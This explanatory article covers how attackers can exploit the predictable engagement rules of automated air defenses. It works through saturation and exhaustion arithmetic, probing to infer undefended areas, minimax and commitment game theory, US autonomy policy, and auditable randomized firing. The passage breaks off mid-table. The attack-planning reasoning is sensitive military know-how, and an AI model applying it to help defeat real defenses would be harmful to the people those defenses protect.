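# Adversaries exploiting predictable engagement rules of automated air defenses

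## How an automated air defense decides what to shoot, and what an attacker can learn of it

An automated air defense is a group of sensors, computers and weapons that finds incoming missiles, rockets, shells, drones or aircraft and shoots at them with little or no human action between shots. Examples include the American Patriot, the Israeli Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun on many warships. Armed forces automated the job because people are too slow. A short-range rocket may stay in the air for less than a minute, and a crew that had to discuss each of thirty rockets would not get past the second before the last one landed.

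To respond that quickly, an air defense needs rules set before the attack. These rules, called the *engagement policy*, determine from sensor reports whether to fire, hold fire or wait, and which interceptor (a missile launched at an incoming object) to use. Attackers study the policy because if they can work out what a battery will shoot at, what it will ignore and how many interceptors it will fire, they can choose the number, mix and timing of their own weapons accordingly. But lawyers, commanders and allied pilots want air defenses to behave predictably. Military researchers have long studied whether a policy predictable enough to satisfy these groups must also help the enemy, and the same question now applies to any AI system that acts on its own within fixed limits.

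### One engagement, from first echo to second shot

The example in this section is a battery with one radar, one control post and a few launchers, guarding a town and an airbase. All the figures for it are imaginary. Part of its behavior follows fixed rules in software, which stay the same until somebody issues a new version. Part depends on settings that the crew or a headquarters enters before or during an operation. People decide the rest on the spot.

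The radar sends out pulses and picks up echoes. The software registers a detection when an echo stands out enough from the background. A fixed rule determines how much is enough, as a compromise between false alarms and missed objects. A setting determines which part of the sky the radar searches. People decide where to park the radar and when to switch it on, which is difficult because a radar gives away its position when it transmits.

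Each radar echo is a single dot. Tracking software links the dots from successive sweeps into a track, an estimate of an object's position, speed and direction. Nearly all of this follows fixed rules, though the number of echoes needed before a track counts as real may be adjustable, and an operator can usually delete a track that is plainly a flock of birds.

The software then classifies the object by comparing its speed, height, path and the shape of its echo with a stored library, and the battery sends an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The method of comparison is fixed, but the library, the codes of the day, the corridors for friendly aircraft and the general permission to fire are settings that can be changed. US and NATO forces use three published levels of permission. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not recognized as friendly,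 under "weapons tight" only at what they have recognized as hostile, and under "weapons hold" only in self-defense or on a direct order. A person can overrule the classification if there is time. This step also includes *discrimination*, telling armed objects from decoys, which is often the hardest part because a good decoy produces the same sensor readings as the real thing.

For rockets, shells and many ballistic missiles the battery can now work out where the object will come down. Once the motor has burned out, gravity and air resistance settle the rest of the path. Leaving air resistance aside, an object at height h that is climbing at vertical speed v and moving forward at speed u will reach the ground after

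t = (v + √(v² + 2gh)) / g

seconds, at a distance of u × t, where g is 9.81 meters per second squared. With h at 2,000 meters, v at 100 and u at 300 meters per second, the object lands after 32.8 seconds, about 9.8 kilometers further on. An error of 1 percent in the forward speed shifts that answer by nearly 100 meters, so the useful result is a patch of ground and not a point.

An *impact-point filter* compares the patch where an object is predicted to land with a map, and ignores the object if nothing protected is there. The physics behind the prediction is fixed, but people choose what the map protects and the safety margin around each protected place. They might include a town and an airbase, for example, and leave out an orchard. The filter is much less useful against drones and cruise missiles because they can turn, so their current path does not reveal their destination.

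Whatever passes the filter joins a queue. A ranking formula might combine the time left, the value of the place under threat and the chance of a successful intercept. The formula is fixed, and the value of each place comes from a priority list that a commander has approved. The software then works out which launcher can reach which object in time. The number of interceptors to fire at each object is a setting based on a human judgment about the *interceptor stock*, the number of defensive missiles available, ready to fire or in reserve, since a force that expects a long war may ration them.

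An air defense battery can fire under manual control, where a person approves each target, or under automatic control, where it fires unless a person stops it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. It calls a weapon operator-supervised and autonomous if it selects and engages targets by itself while an operator can still step in and end the engagement. Some air defenses can work either way, and the choice of mode is among the most important settings a commander controls. Other weapons also offer this choice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission alone but, according to the company's chief executive in 2023,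 still waits for an operator's approval before it attacks.

US targeting doctrine in general is moving toward the supervised model. In a revision approved in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Air-defense crews have worked with similar systems for decades.

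After the shot, the radar checks whether the track has ended or broken into debris, and the battery may fire again. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, independent of the others, two fired together stop the target with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Firing one, and a second only if the first misses, gives the same probability but uses an average of 1.2 interceptors instead of two. With 24 interceptors, the first method can handle 12 targets and the second about 20. The second method needs time to look between shots. The method is a setting that people can change when time runs short.

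### Where the sequence gives way

Most of the evidence on attackers who fit their attacks to a defense concerns ignored impact areas, limited stock or limited simultaneous capacity.

The impact-point filter deliberately leaves some ground undefended. This is sensible as long as the map is accurate, but it can do harm if something valuable has moved into an undefended area since the last update, if the predicted impact point is off by more than the margin, or if the object changes course after the software has classified it as harmless. An attacker who records where enough rockets land without being intercepted can also work out roughly which areas are undefended.

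*Exhaustion* means running down the defender's stock of interceptors over one or more attacks. Decoys do this as well as warheads if the defense cannot tell the two apart, and they are usually cheaper.

A battery can run out of guidance channels while its launchers are still full. Suppose it can guide six interceptors at once, each engagement occupies a channel for 20 seconds, and an incoming object stays within reach for 40. Each channel can then serve two objects, for a total of twelve. If thirteen arrive together, at least one gets through, however many interceptors remain. *Saturation* occurs when more targets arrive at once than the defense can engage in the time available, and an armed object that gets past is a *leaker*. Saturation also speeds up exhaustion of the interceptor supply, because the crew has no time to check the result of the first shot and so fires two at once.

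Stock and capacity are hardware limits. A battery with 24 interceptors can fire no more than 24 before reloading, whatever its engagement policy is and whether or not the enemy knows it. Heavy damage from a large attack therefore does not by itself prove that the enemy exploited a rule, because the attack may have simply exceeded these limits.

### What an attacker can know

"The enemy knows our system" can mean at least three things, which arguments about secrecy often confuse. The enemy may know the *rule*, meaning the engagement policy and its settings. The enemy may know the *state*, meaning how many interceptors remain, where the radars and launchers are, and what is under repair. Or the enemy may know the *decision* about to be made, such as whether a particular launcher will fire at a particular rocket.

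Knowing the battery's current state as well as its firing rule helps an attacker considerably. Suppose an attacker knows for certain that the battery fires two interceptors at everything heading for the town. If the attacker also knows that 24 interceptors are left, then (leaving reloads and saturation aside) sending 13 rockets ensures that one meets no resistance. An attacker who knows only that the stock is between 24 and 80 must send 41 to be sure of the same result. Keeping the stock secret therefore means the attacker needs about three times as many rockets to be certain, even if the rule is public.

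If the same inputs always lead to the same action, an attacker who knows the rule and the full state, and who can foresee the sensor picture, can predict the decision. A randomized policy sets only the probability of each action and then draws one, so the same attacker can predict only those probabilities. Knowledge of the rule, the state and the decision also goes out of date at different rates. A rule may hold for years and a priority list for weeks, but a stock figure can be wrong by evening, and knowing a decision is useless a few seconds after the shot.

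Attackers learn the rules partly from manuals, budget papers, export brochures, patents, research articles and accident inquiries, which describe in outline how systems behave. Directive 3000.09 is on a public website, so anyone can find out which kinds of automatic defense the US military treats as routine. Documents reveal much less about a system's current state, such as how many interceptors it has on a given night.

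An attacker can learn more by owning the same equipment. Manufacturers sell air defenses to many countries, allies fall out, and armies capture one another's launchers. A state with its own copy can run trials at leisure and learn the fixed rules better than it could from any document. It still lacks the other owner's map, priority list and codes, because these settings do not ship with the product. This is one reason the distinction between rules and settings matters to a defender.

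An attacker can also learn by watching. Interceptions are bright, loud and visible for miles, and bystanders film them. Counting launches gives an estimate of how many interceptors have been used, satellite pictures may show launchers, and a record of which objects drew fire gives evidence of the engagement rules. But an observer has trouble separating the effect of the rules from the effect of the battery's current state. If a battery did not fire at a rocket, the system may have classed the rocket as harmless, or the battery may have been out of interceptors.

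An attacker can also probe deliberately, by sending something cheap to see how the battery responds. Suppose the attacker thinks a certain area is equally likely to be on or off the protected map. If the area is off the map, the battery never fires. If it is on the map, the battery still fails to fire one time in five, because the radar missed the object or the launcher was busy. After one probe without a response, the chance that the area is off the map rises from 50 percent to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent. After two, it is 96 percent. The calculation assumes that the map stays the same between probes and that the two failures to fire are independent. A defender can upset both assumptions by redrawing the map or holding fire on purpose, though holding fire at something armed risks letting it hit its target.

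The decision is the hardest of the three to learn directly. Without an informer or a tap on the battery's communications, an attacker has to infer it from the rule and the state before it is out of date.

### Predictable, auditable, exploitable

These words often travel together, as if each brought the others along. They name separate properties.

A policy is *predictable* to a person who, knowing the situation, can tell in advance what the system will do, or at least the limits within which it will act. This depends on what the person knows about the system. The commander knows the settings and stock figures, an allied pilot knows the corridors and codes, and the enemy knows what it has learned by reading, buying, watching and probing.

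A policy is *auditable* if a reviewer can check, before or after use, whether the system follows its stated policy. The reviewer needs access to that policy and to records of settings, sensor data and shots, but the public does not. The Department of Defense asks in its directive for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", a group that does not include enemy officers.

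A *best response* is the attack that does the most damage given what the attacker knows of the defender's policy. A policy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses to a best response than the best available policy would. If a best response destroys seven buildings under the present policy, and the best policy for the same hardware would still lose four, the exploitability is three. The other four are lost because the defender has too few interceptors, so changing the rules would not save them.

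An air defense system can be predictable, auditable or exploitable without being all three. A battery with more interceptors and guidance channels than the enemy has rockets can fire at everything, in full view, and the enemy gains nothing from being able to predict it. A sealed system that fires at any fast object and keeps no records is predictable to anyone who has watched it for a week, but nobody can audit it. A policy that chooses its actions at random and logs every draw is fully auditable, though no one can forecast its next action. The worst case is a trained classifier whose owners cannot predict or explain its behavior on odd inputs, and which an attacker can exploit with an odd input found by trial and error.

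As that last case shows, opacity does not always hurt attackers, even if predictability helps them. It hurts them only if they know less about the system than its owner does, and an attacker with time and a copy of the system may come to know more.

### Why anyone wants predictability

Lawyers want predictability because they have to judge a weapon before anybody uses it. The Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever its services acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For weapons that need senior approval, it requires a preliminary review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. A reviewer has to decide whether the weapon is consistent with the law of war, which among other things forbids attacks that do not distinguish between military targets and civilians. The reviewer cannot decide this if nobody can foresee how the weapon will behave.

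When events move too fast for spoken orders, commanders can control an air defense only if its behavior is predictable. US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without manual control. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal definition and that US diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. For an air defense, people exercise most of this judgment when they choose the settings, hours or days ahead, and they can do so only if they can foresee what those settings will make the system do. As a safeguard for when they cannot, the policy requires a system to break off or get further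 input from an operator if it is unable to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended.

Friendly pilots' lives depend on predictable engagement rules. They fly agreed routes and transmit agreed codes because they expect the battery below to respond as agreed. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew, after the systems had classified both aircraft as missiles. British investigators of the Tornado loss found that the criteria for recognizing a radar-seeking missile were broad enough to include a friendly jet, so a battery can follow a predictable rule and still misidentify an aircraft.

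In its 2021 position on autonomous weapon systems, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for the laws of war, urged governments to prohibit unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on all others, covering the kinds of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and use without effective human supervision. A battery that fires only at incoming rockets over a mapped area, with an operator watching, fits fairly well within those limits.

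The committee is concerned with effects, and its wording allows some unpredictability in individual shots. A commander can know that a battery will only ever shoot at rockets heading for the town, and roughly how much debris will fall and where, without knowing which of two rockets it will shoot first. On that reading, a defender could meet the Red Cross demand and still keep the enemy from predicting the battery's next decision. A stricter reading, under which users must be able to foresee every shot, would rule this out, but it would also rule out much ordinary air defense, where radar noise can change the decision in a close case.

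### What US policy asks of testing

The public text of Directive 3000.09 took effect on January 25, 2023, replacing a 2012 edition. It sets conditions and an approval procedure. Contrary to a common misreading, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to June 5, 2026, which put the deadline at September 3. In July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No new edition is publicly known to have replaced the 2023 text, so that is the version to go by.

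It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a system will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", whichever route the weapon took through procurement. Testers must look for unanticipated emergent behavior, repeat tests after software changes to make sure that safety features have not degraded, and confirm that systems with AI can be reprogrammed quickly when new data comes in. The glossary lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure, along with coding errors and human mistakes. By that definition, a battery has failed if it wastes its ammunition on decoys because an enemy has understood its rules, even if its code ran as written.

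The Department of Defense requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Air defenses are exempt if an operator supervises them, they defend crewed installations, ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and they select only objects, not people, as targets. The exemption is understandable, since these weapons are old, familiar and used against immediate threats to the people nearby. But it also means that a substantial change in the countermeasures expected from an enemy does not trigger a new senior review, as it can for weapons that aren't exempt.

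The directive otherwise imposes only a general duty to monitor whether changes in the design or the operating environment call for more tests. This monitoring is meant to ensure that the weapon still does not fire at unintended targets and that outsiders still cannot tamper with it. An enemy who sends rockets through areas the battery has learned to ignore, without hacking anything, is harder to fit under either aim. The glossary does not define an adaptive adversary, and the directive sets no measure, such as exploitability, for reporting how much an adversary gained by adapting. A team that tried three decoy types could therefore claim to have met the standard, as could a team that spent a year searching for an attacker's best response.

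CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would be useful for air defense because it would mean testing the engagement policy itself, which can fail against a clever opponent even when every missile and radar performs to specification.

It is uncertain how closely practice follows the written standard, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed at best. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, of ten officials on ten military AI projects. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The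 sample was small, at ten projects out of more than 300, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey used a 2021 memo on responsible AI as its standard, not Directive 3000.09. The monitoring finding still matters, because a defense can counter opponents who adapt only if someone notices that they have adapted.

The other pressure is for speed, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* shows. On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order to get counter-drone weapons to units faster. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. Services that face the same threat must accept each other's test results, and nobody may repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Much of this is sensible, because the delays did harm too. But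 an enemy can change tactics without any change to the defender's equipment or paperwork. The age of the evidence behind an approval will therefore depend on whether reviewers count a new tactic as a material change.

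## Game theory: when an announced policy costs nothing

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that when two sides have exactly opposed interests, each has a policy it could announce to the other without losing anything. The policy usually has to be randomized, and the side using it has to hide the result of each random choice until the opponent has acted. An air defense that met those conditions would have zero exploitability, however long the enemy studied its rules.

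Von Neumann's theorem belongs to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. A game theorist lists the actions open to each side and the gain or loss from every pair of actions. The contest is *zero-sum* if one side's loss is always the other's gain. This describes air defense fairly well if the attacker wants to maximize damage, the defender wants to minimize it, and both measure it the same way.

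### One interceptor and two sites

Suppose a defender has one interceptor that never misses, and an attacker has one missile. Site A is worth 3 to both sides and site B is worth 1. The defender has to place the interceptor at one site before the missile comes, and it can protect only that site.

If the defender follows a fixed rule and the attacker knows it, the attacker fires at the undefended site. The defender therefore loses 1 by always defending A and 3 by always defending B.

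Now let the defender protect A with probability p. A missile aimed at A, which is worth 3, gets through with probability 1 − p, for an average loss of 3(1 − p). A missile aimed at B gets through with probability p, for an average loss of p. The attacker will choose the target with the larger average loss, so the defender does best by making the two losses equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the average loss is then 0.75 whichever target the attacker chooses.

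| Policy | Average loss if the missile goes to A | Average loss if it goes to B | Loss to a best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Always defend B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Defend A with probability 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Randomizing with the wrong probabilities can be worse than not randomizing. Any policy that defends A less than two-thirds of the time, including the coin toss, loses more than the better fixed rule.

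The attacker can also choose its probabilities this way. If it aims at A with probability 1/4 and at B with probability 3/4, a defender at A loses 3/4 × 1 on average and a defender at B loses 1/4 × 3, which is 0.75 in both cases. So the attacker can guarantee average damage of 0.75 without knowing the defender's policy, and the defender can limit its average loss to 0.75 even if the attacker knows everything except the result of the draw. Hiding the probabilities would therefore gain the defender nothing against an attacker able to work this out.

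Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that the two guarantees meet in every two-player zero-sum contest with a finite list of actions. If L is the defender's average loss, the theorem reads

min over σ of max over a of L(σ, a) = max over τ of min over d of L(d, τ)

where σ is a randomized policy for the defender, a is a single action by the attacker, τ is a randomized policy for the attacker and d is a single action by the defender. The number on both sides is the *value* of the game, here 0.75.

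A fixed rule is a randomized policy that gives one action a probability of 1, as Ho, Rajagopalan and colleagues (2021) note in *Game Theory in defence applications*. The best randomized policy can therefore never do worse than the best fixed rule, provided that the draw stays secret. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. Announcing that you will play rock is foolish, but announcing that you will play each move a third of the time does not hurt "one bit". He makes an exception for opponents who play badly. If an attacker always aims at A, always defending A would reduce the loss to zero. But a defender who leaves the safe policy to exploit this becomes exploitable if the attacker drops the habit.

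How much a defender loses by following a fixed rule depends on how similar the targets are in value. If A is worth a and B is worth b, with a at least as large as b, the best probability of defending A is a/(a + b), the value of the game is ab/(a + b), and the exploitability of always defending A is b²/(a + b). This exploitability is 0.5 when both sites are worth 1, and about 0.03 when A is worth 30 and B is worth 1. A defender with one site worth far more than the rest can therefore follow a fixed rule openly and lose almost nothing by doing so.

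For larger contests, computers find the best probabilities by *linear programming*, a standard method for optimizing a quantity under a list of constraints. The computation grows at a manageable rate with the size of the table of actions, but the table can be enormous. There are 38,567,100 ways to divide 24 identical interceptors among ten places, even ignoring timing. Analysts therefore have to simplify the table, and the guarantee covers only the attacks they included. If an enemy has a drone that can approach from a direction missing from the table, a policy with zero exploitability on paper may be highly exploitable in the field.

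### Keeping the draw secret

Cryptographers divide public from secret information in a similar way. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the system. Only the key should have to stay secret, because users can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a system. In an air defense, the engagement policy and its probabilities correspond to the system, and the random draw corresponds to the key. An enemy who captures a launcher and reads the probabilities from its software gains nothing if the defender chose them correctly.

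A secret draw protects less than a secret key because it is easier to guess. A modern key has too many possible values to guess, while the draw in the two-site example has only two, so an attacker will often guess correctly. The loss of 0.75 already includes those correct guesses.

If the attacker learns the draw before launching, the randomized policy becomes worse than the fixed one. The interceptor is at A three times in four, and the attacker then destroys B, for a loss of 1. It is at B one time in four, and the attacker then destroys A, for a loss of 3. The average loss is 1.5, twice the value of the game, while always defending A would lose only 1. Conitzer makes the general point that announcing the probabilities differs from letting the opponent see which action was drawn. If the opponent will see the draw, the defender has no reason to randomize and should choose the best fixed action.

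Suppose the draw leaks with some probability that the defender can estimate. The average loss under the 3/4 policy is then 0.75 plus 0.75 times that probability. At a probability of one-third, this loss reaches 1, the same as the loss from always protecting A. The defender should therefore keep the 3/4 policy if the probability is below one-third and always protect A if it is above. No other mixture does better in either case.

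The choice of what to randomize affects how much time an enemy has to learn the result of a draw and use it. Software can make a draw just before a shot, which leaves almost no time. If a launcher takes two hours to move, satellites and bystanders can see the result of the draw while it is on the way. Poor random numbers can also reveal draws. If a battery's software generates its draws from the time on its clock, an enemy with a copy of the software may be able to generate them too.

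### Moving first

*Commitment* means fixing a policy before the opponent moves, so that the opponent can respond to it. In a zero-sum contest, committing to the best randomized policy neither helps nor harms the side that commits. When the two sides' interests are only partly opposed, committing can help, because a known policy changes what the opponent wants to do.

In Conitzer's standard example, two players each get 1 point if they choose at the same time. One of the first player's two actions earns it more points whatever the second does, so the second expects that action and responds to it. If the first player can bind itself to the other action, the second player's best reply changes and the first gets 2 points. If it binds itself to a random mixture that puts slightly more than half the probability on that other action, it gets almost 2.5 on average. A non-binding promise would not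 work, because the second player knows the first would gain by breaking it.

The air-defense example works the same way if the attacker has aims of its own. Suppose A is still worth 3 to the defender and B 1, but the attacker values the two sites equally, perhaps because hitting either would bring the same publicity. It will then attack whichever site the missile is more likely to reach. If the defender announces that it will protect A 51 percent of the time, it steers the attacker to B, the site it values less, and loses only 0.51 on average. If the two sides chose at the same time, the defender would lose 0.75 on average at the equilibrium (the pair of policies from which neither side would gain by departing alone).

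Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a side which commits to a randomized policy can expect to do at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous contest. The intuition is that this side can always announce the policy it would have used anyway, and it may find a better one. Ties complicate the proof. At exactly 50 percent, the attacker in the example has no reason to prefer B, so the defender announced 51. Guo, Gan and colleagues, in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, examine the usual assumption that a defender can settle ties with such a tiny adjustment. The defender may not be able to if, for example, every launcher position that protects A better also protects B better.

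Conitzer and the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 how to calculate the best commitment. For each action the attacker might take, a computer finds the defender's best policy among those that make this action the attacker's best response. It then picks the best of these policies. The calculation is fast, relative to the size of the table, when the defender knows what the attacker wants. It becomes much harder when there are several kinds of attacker the defender might face.

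A defender often does not know whether the enemy has watched closely enough to learn its policy, so it cannot tell whether it is moving first or at the same time. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) extends earlier work by Yin on this problem, which also affects the software that airport police use to randomize patrols. In the paper's model, a defender spreads resources over targets and an attacker chooses one target. If a resource that can protect a group of targets can also protect any part of that group, every policy that is best to announce is also an equilibrium policy when both sides move at the same time. In the television example, both policies are to defend A half the time, apart from the small adjustment that breaks the tie. The defender can therefore use the same policy whether or not the attacker is watching, though it loses less if the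 attacker is. The result does not automatically extend to a salvo, in which the attacker chooses many targets at once.

### When a public allocation is better than a secret one

A defender can prefer to make its defenses public even when it is uncertain of the attacker's aims, as it usually is. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) summarizes a model she developed with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson. The defender divides protective spending among several sites. Every dollar spent on a site lowers the chance that an attack there will succeed, and the first dollars lower it the most. The attacker sees how the money was divided and strikes the site where the chance of success, multiplied by the site's value to the attacker, is greatest. The defender knows only how likely the attacker is to value the sites in each possible way.

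In this model the defender does better by publishing its allocation. Publishing cannot leave it worse off, because it could always publish the allocation it would have chosen in secret, and a visible defense at the most valuable sites pushes the attacker toward less damaging ones. If the attacker loses something by attacking, visible defenses may also persuade it not to attack at all. A site can also be too well protected, because security at one site increases the danger at others. But a defender that has spent its money badly may prefer to keep its allocation secret.

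The best allocation in Bier's model needs no randomization because money can be divided among sites, but an interceptor can't be divided. Bier discusses a similar case, air marshals, the armed guards on some American flights. If the government cannot afford marshals for every flight, it seems better off hiding which flights have them. For an air defense, this suggests publicizing shelters and reinforced hangars but keeping secret where a scarce interceptor is on a given night. Missile-defense analysts have also designed openly known allocations of interceptors, such as the *Prim-Read defense*, which forces the attacker to use at least a set number of weapons for each unit of damage.

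Bier cautions that secrecy and deception can still be useful. Some attackers do not know what is valuable and try to find out by looking at what the defender protects. In the two-site example, they could infer from the published policy that A is worth three times as much as B, because it is defended three times as often. Revealing this does not help the missile attacker, since the missile does 0.75 of damage on average whichever site it targets. But it could do considerable harm if the same enemy also has saboteurs.

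### Misjudging the attacker

A defender who relies on a belief about the attacker's aims risks a larger loss than under the minimax policy if that belief is wrong. Suppose the defender announces 51 percent protection for A because it believes the attacker values both sites equally. If the attacker actually values A three times as highly as B, it fires at A and the average loss is 3 × 0.49, or 1.47. The minimax policy would have lost an average of 0.75 whatever the attacker's aims.

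Leaving aside the small nudge, a defender that tries to steer the attacker loses 0.5 if it has judged the attacker correctly and 1.5 if it has not. This policy beats the minimax policy only if the defender is more than 75 percent sure of its judgment. Few intelligence services can be that sure of an enemy's target list, particularly in the first weeks of a war. The minimax policy still depends on how the defender values its own sites, but a government is better placed to know that.

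### Leaving a town to chance

Suppose town A has three times as many people as town B. Many would object to a policy that randomly leaves A unprotected one day in four. If people there died in an attack on one of those days, the official in charge would have to explain to their families that an interceptor existed but a random draw had sent it elsewhere.

The alternatives also leave some people unprotected. The best fixed rule never defends B, so an attacker who knows the rule can destroy the town with certainty. If both sides use their best randomized policies, the missile destroys B with probability 9/16 and A with probability 1/16, and the interceptor stops it with probability 6/16. The people of A take on a small new risk, but B's destruction is no longer certain. Philosophers often defend lotteries as a fair way to share something that cannot be divided, and a weighted lottery also takes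 account of how many people are at risk in each town.

Equal treatment also increases losses. Bier cites a journalist's observation that officials from small American states, when asked about relative risk, spoke of their citizens' right to the same protection as everyone else. In the example, equal protection means a coin toss. If the attacker plays a best response, this doubles the loss from 0.75 to 1.5, and most of the extra danger falls on the larger town.

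The objection is stronger against a battery that lets a warhead fall on a town because of a random draw, even though it has an interceptor ready and no other use for it. The minimax argument does not require this in the two-site case, where the defender draws lots only because it cannot protect both towns. With a second interceptor, it would openly defend both every day. A rule that rations interceptors for later attacks is a harder case, because it may let an armed missile through today to save more people next week. That decision needs a moral justification that game theory cannot supply, whether or not the rule uses chance.

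Governments also care about the risk of a large loss, which the averages don't show. Always defending A guarantees a loss of 1, while the randomized policy sometimes loses 3. If losing A would end the war, A is worth more than 3, and the best policy defends it more often. But a government that refuses on principle to leave A uncovered even for a day has chosen the fixed rule, and should account for the loss of B.

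### Auditing a policy that uses chance

Randomization is easy to abuse. A crew can ignore a draw it dislikes, or an official can favor a hometown and claim the choice was random. Overrides also void the guarantee. If the crew quietly moves the interceptor back to A whenever the draw assigns it to B, the policy becomes "always defend A", and an observant attacker will notice.

Publishing the code does not solve the problem. In a London School of Economics blog post, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll explains why, using the example of a computerized lottery. A reviewer can confirm that the program calls for a random choice. But such programs often take their randomness from passing conditions, such as the time of day or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate later to check who should have won.

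*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes technical methods for verifying that an automated decision complied with a standard set in advance. Its examples include deciding which taxpayers to audit and which visas to grant. Co-author Ed Felten had earlier proposed a version for airport checkpoints, described in Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012). The security agency picks a random value in the morning and seals it. At the end of the day, the public can open the seal and check that the agency chose passengers by the announced random method rather than by their looks.

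A defender could adapt the method as follows. It gives its auditors the policy, including the probability of 3/4. Before each period, it generates a *seed*, a long secret random number, and gives them a digital fingerprint of it. Anyone with the seed can compute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly recover the seed from the fingerprint or find a second seed that matches. For each decision, the software combines the seed with the decision's number to produce a fraction between 0 and 1, and the interceptor goes to A if the fraction is below 0.75. When the period ends, the defender reveals the seed. The auditors check it against the fingerprint, recompute every draw and compare the results with the log of what the battery did. The defender uses a new seed for each period so that the enemy can't use a revealed seed to predict later draws.

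A dishonest defender might try thousands of seeds in private and seal the one that gives the draws it wants. The blog Educated Guesswork sets three conditions for a trustworthy seed: people can verify it, nobody can predict it, and nobody who might cheat controls it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses public numbers such as lottery results to choose members of its nominating committee. An air defense cannot rely on public numbers alone, because the enemy could read them too. It can seal a secret seed first and then combine it with a lottery result announced afterward, which the defender could not have foreseen when choosing the seed the enemy lacks.

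Auditors can also compare frequencies with the announced policy, but this is a weak test when there are few decisions. Over 100 draws, an honest 3/4 policy will defend A between 67 and 83 times in about 95 percent of cases, and a crew that defends A 85 percent of the time will fall outside that range more often than not. Over 20 draws, the honest range is roughly 11 to 18 and the same crew would average 17, so it would usually pass. Frequencies also don't show whether an enemy can predict the choices. A battery that repeatedly defends A for three days and B on the fourth has exactly the right frequency, but an enemy who spots the pattern can do damage averaging 1.5 a day. Recomputing the draws from the seed would expose both the biased crew and the repeating pattern.

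Cleared military auditors can see the whole record, but allies or the public may need assurance without access to its secrets. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), Felten considers a checkpoint that searches everyone on a secret list and 5 percent of everyone else. Cryptography can let a traveler verify that the choice was correct without learning whether it came from the list or from chance. In a talk, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, Kroll outlined a broader scheme that combines sealed values with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. An ally could in principle confirm that a battery had followed its policy without learning how many interceptors it had left. The proof would still depend on an accurate log, and cryptography cannot show that a radar operator recorded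 what was really in the sky.

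## Missile-allocation studies: hidden, published and assumed defenses

During the Cold War, American analysts studied a much larger version of the problem of choosing which of two sites to defend with one interceptor. A nuclear attack might bring thousands of warheads against hundreds of missile silos, bases and cities, and a defender with too few interceptors for all of them would have to decide how many to give each. *Survey of Investigations into the Missile Allocation Problem* (Chow, 1985) reviews 35 years of work on this question and lists six factors that determine the answer, including what each side knows about the other.

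Many of the studies share a simple model. A warhead destroys its target unless an interceptor stops it, an interceptor never misses but can stop only one warhead, and the defender assigns every interceptor to a target before the attack. A target is therefore destroyed if it receives more warheads than it has interceptors. Both sides know the total numbers of warheads and interceptors. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker also knows how many interceptors protect each target.

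### Nine targets and eighteen warheads

Suppose a defender has nine equally valuable targets and nine interceptors, and the attacker has 18 warheads. The obvious division is one interceptor per target. An attacker who knows this can destroy all nine targets by sending two warheads to each, one to use up the interceptor and one to hit the target.

The alternative is *preferential defense*, which means defending some targets strongly and others not at all. The defender randomly assigns no interceptors to three targets, one each to another three, and two each to the last three, again using nine in total. The attacker may know the full scheme, but not how many interceptors each target received.

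| Warheads sent to one target | Chance of destroying it | Targets destroyed per warhead, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 9 | 1/3 |
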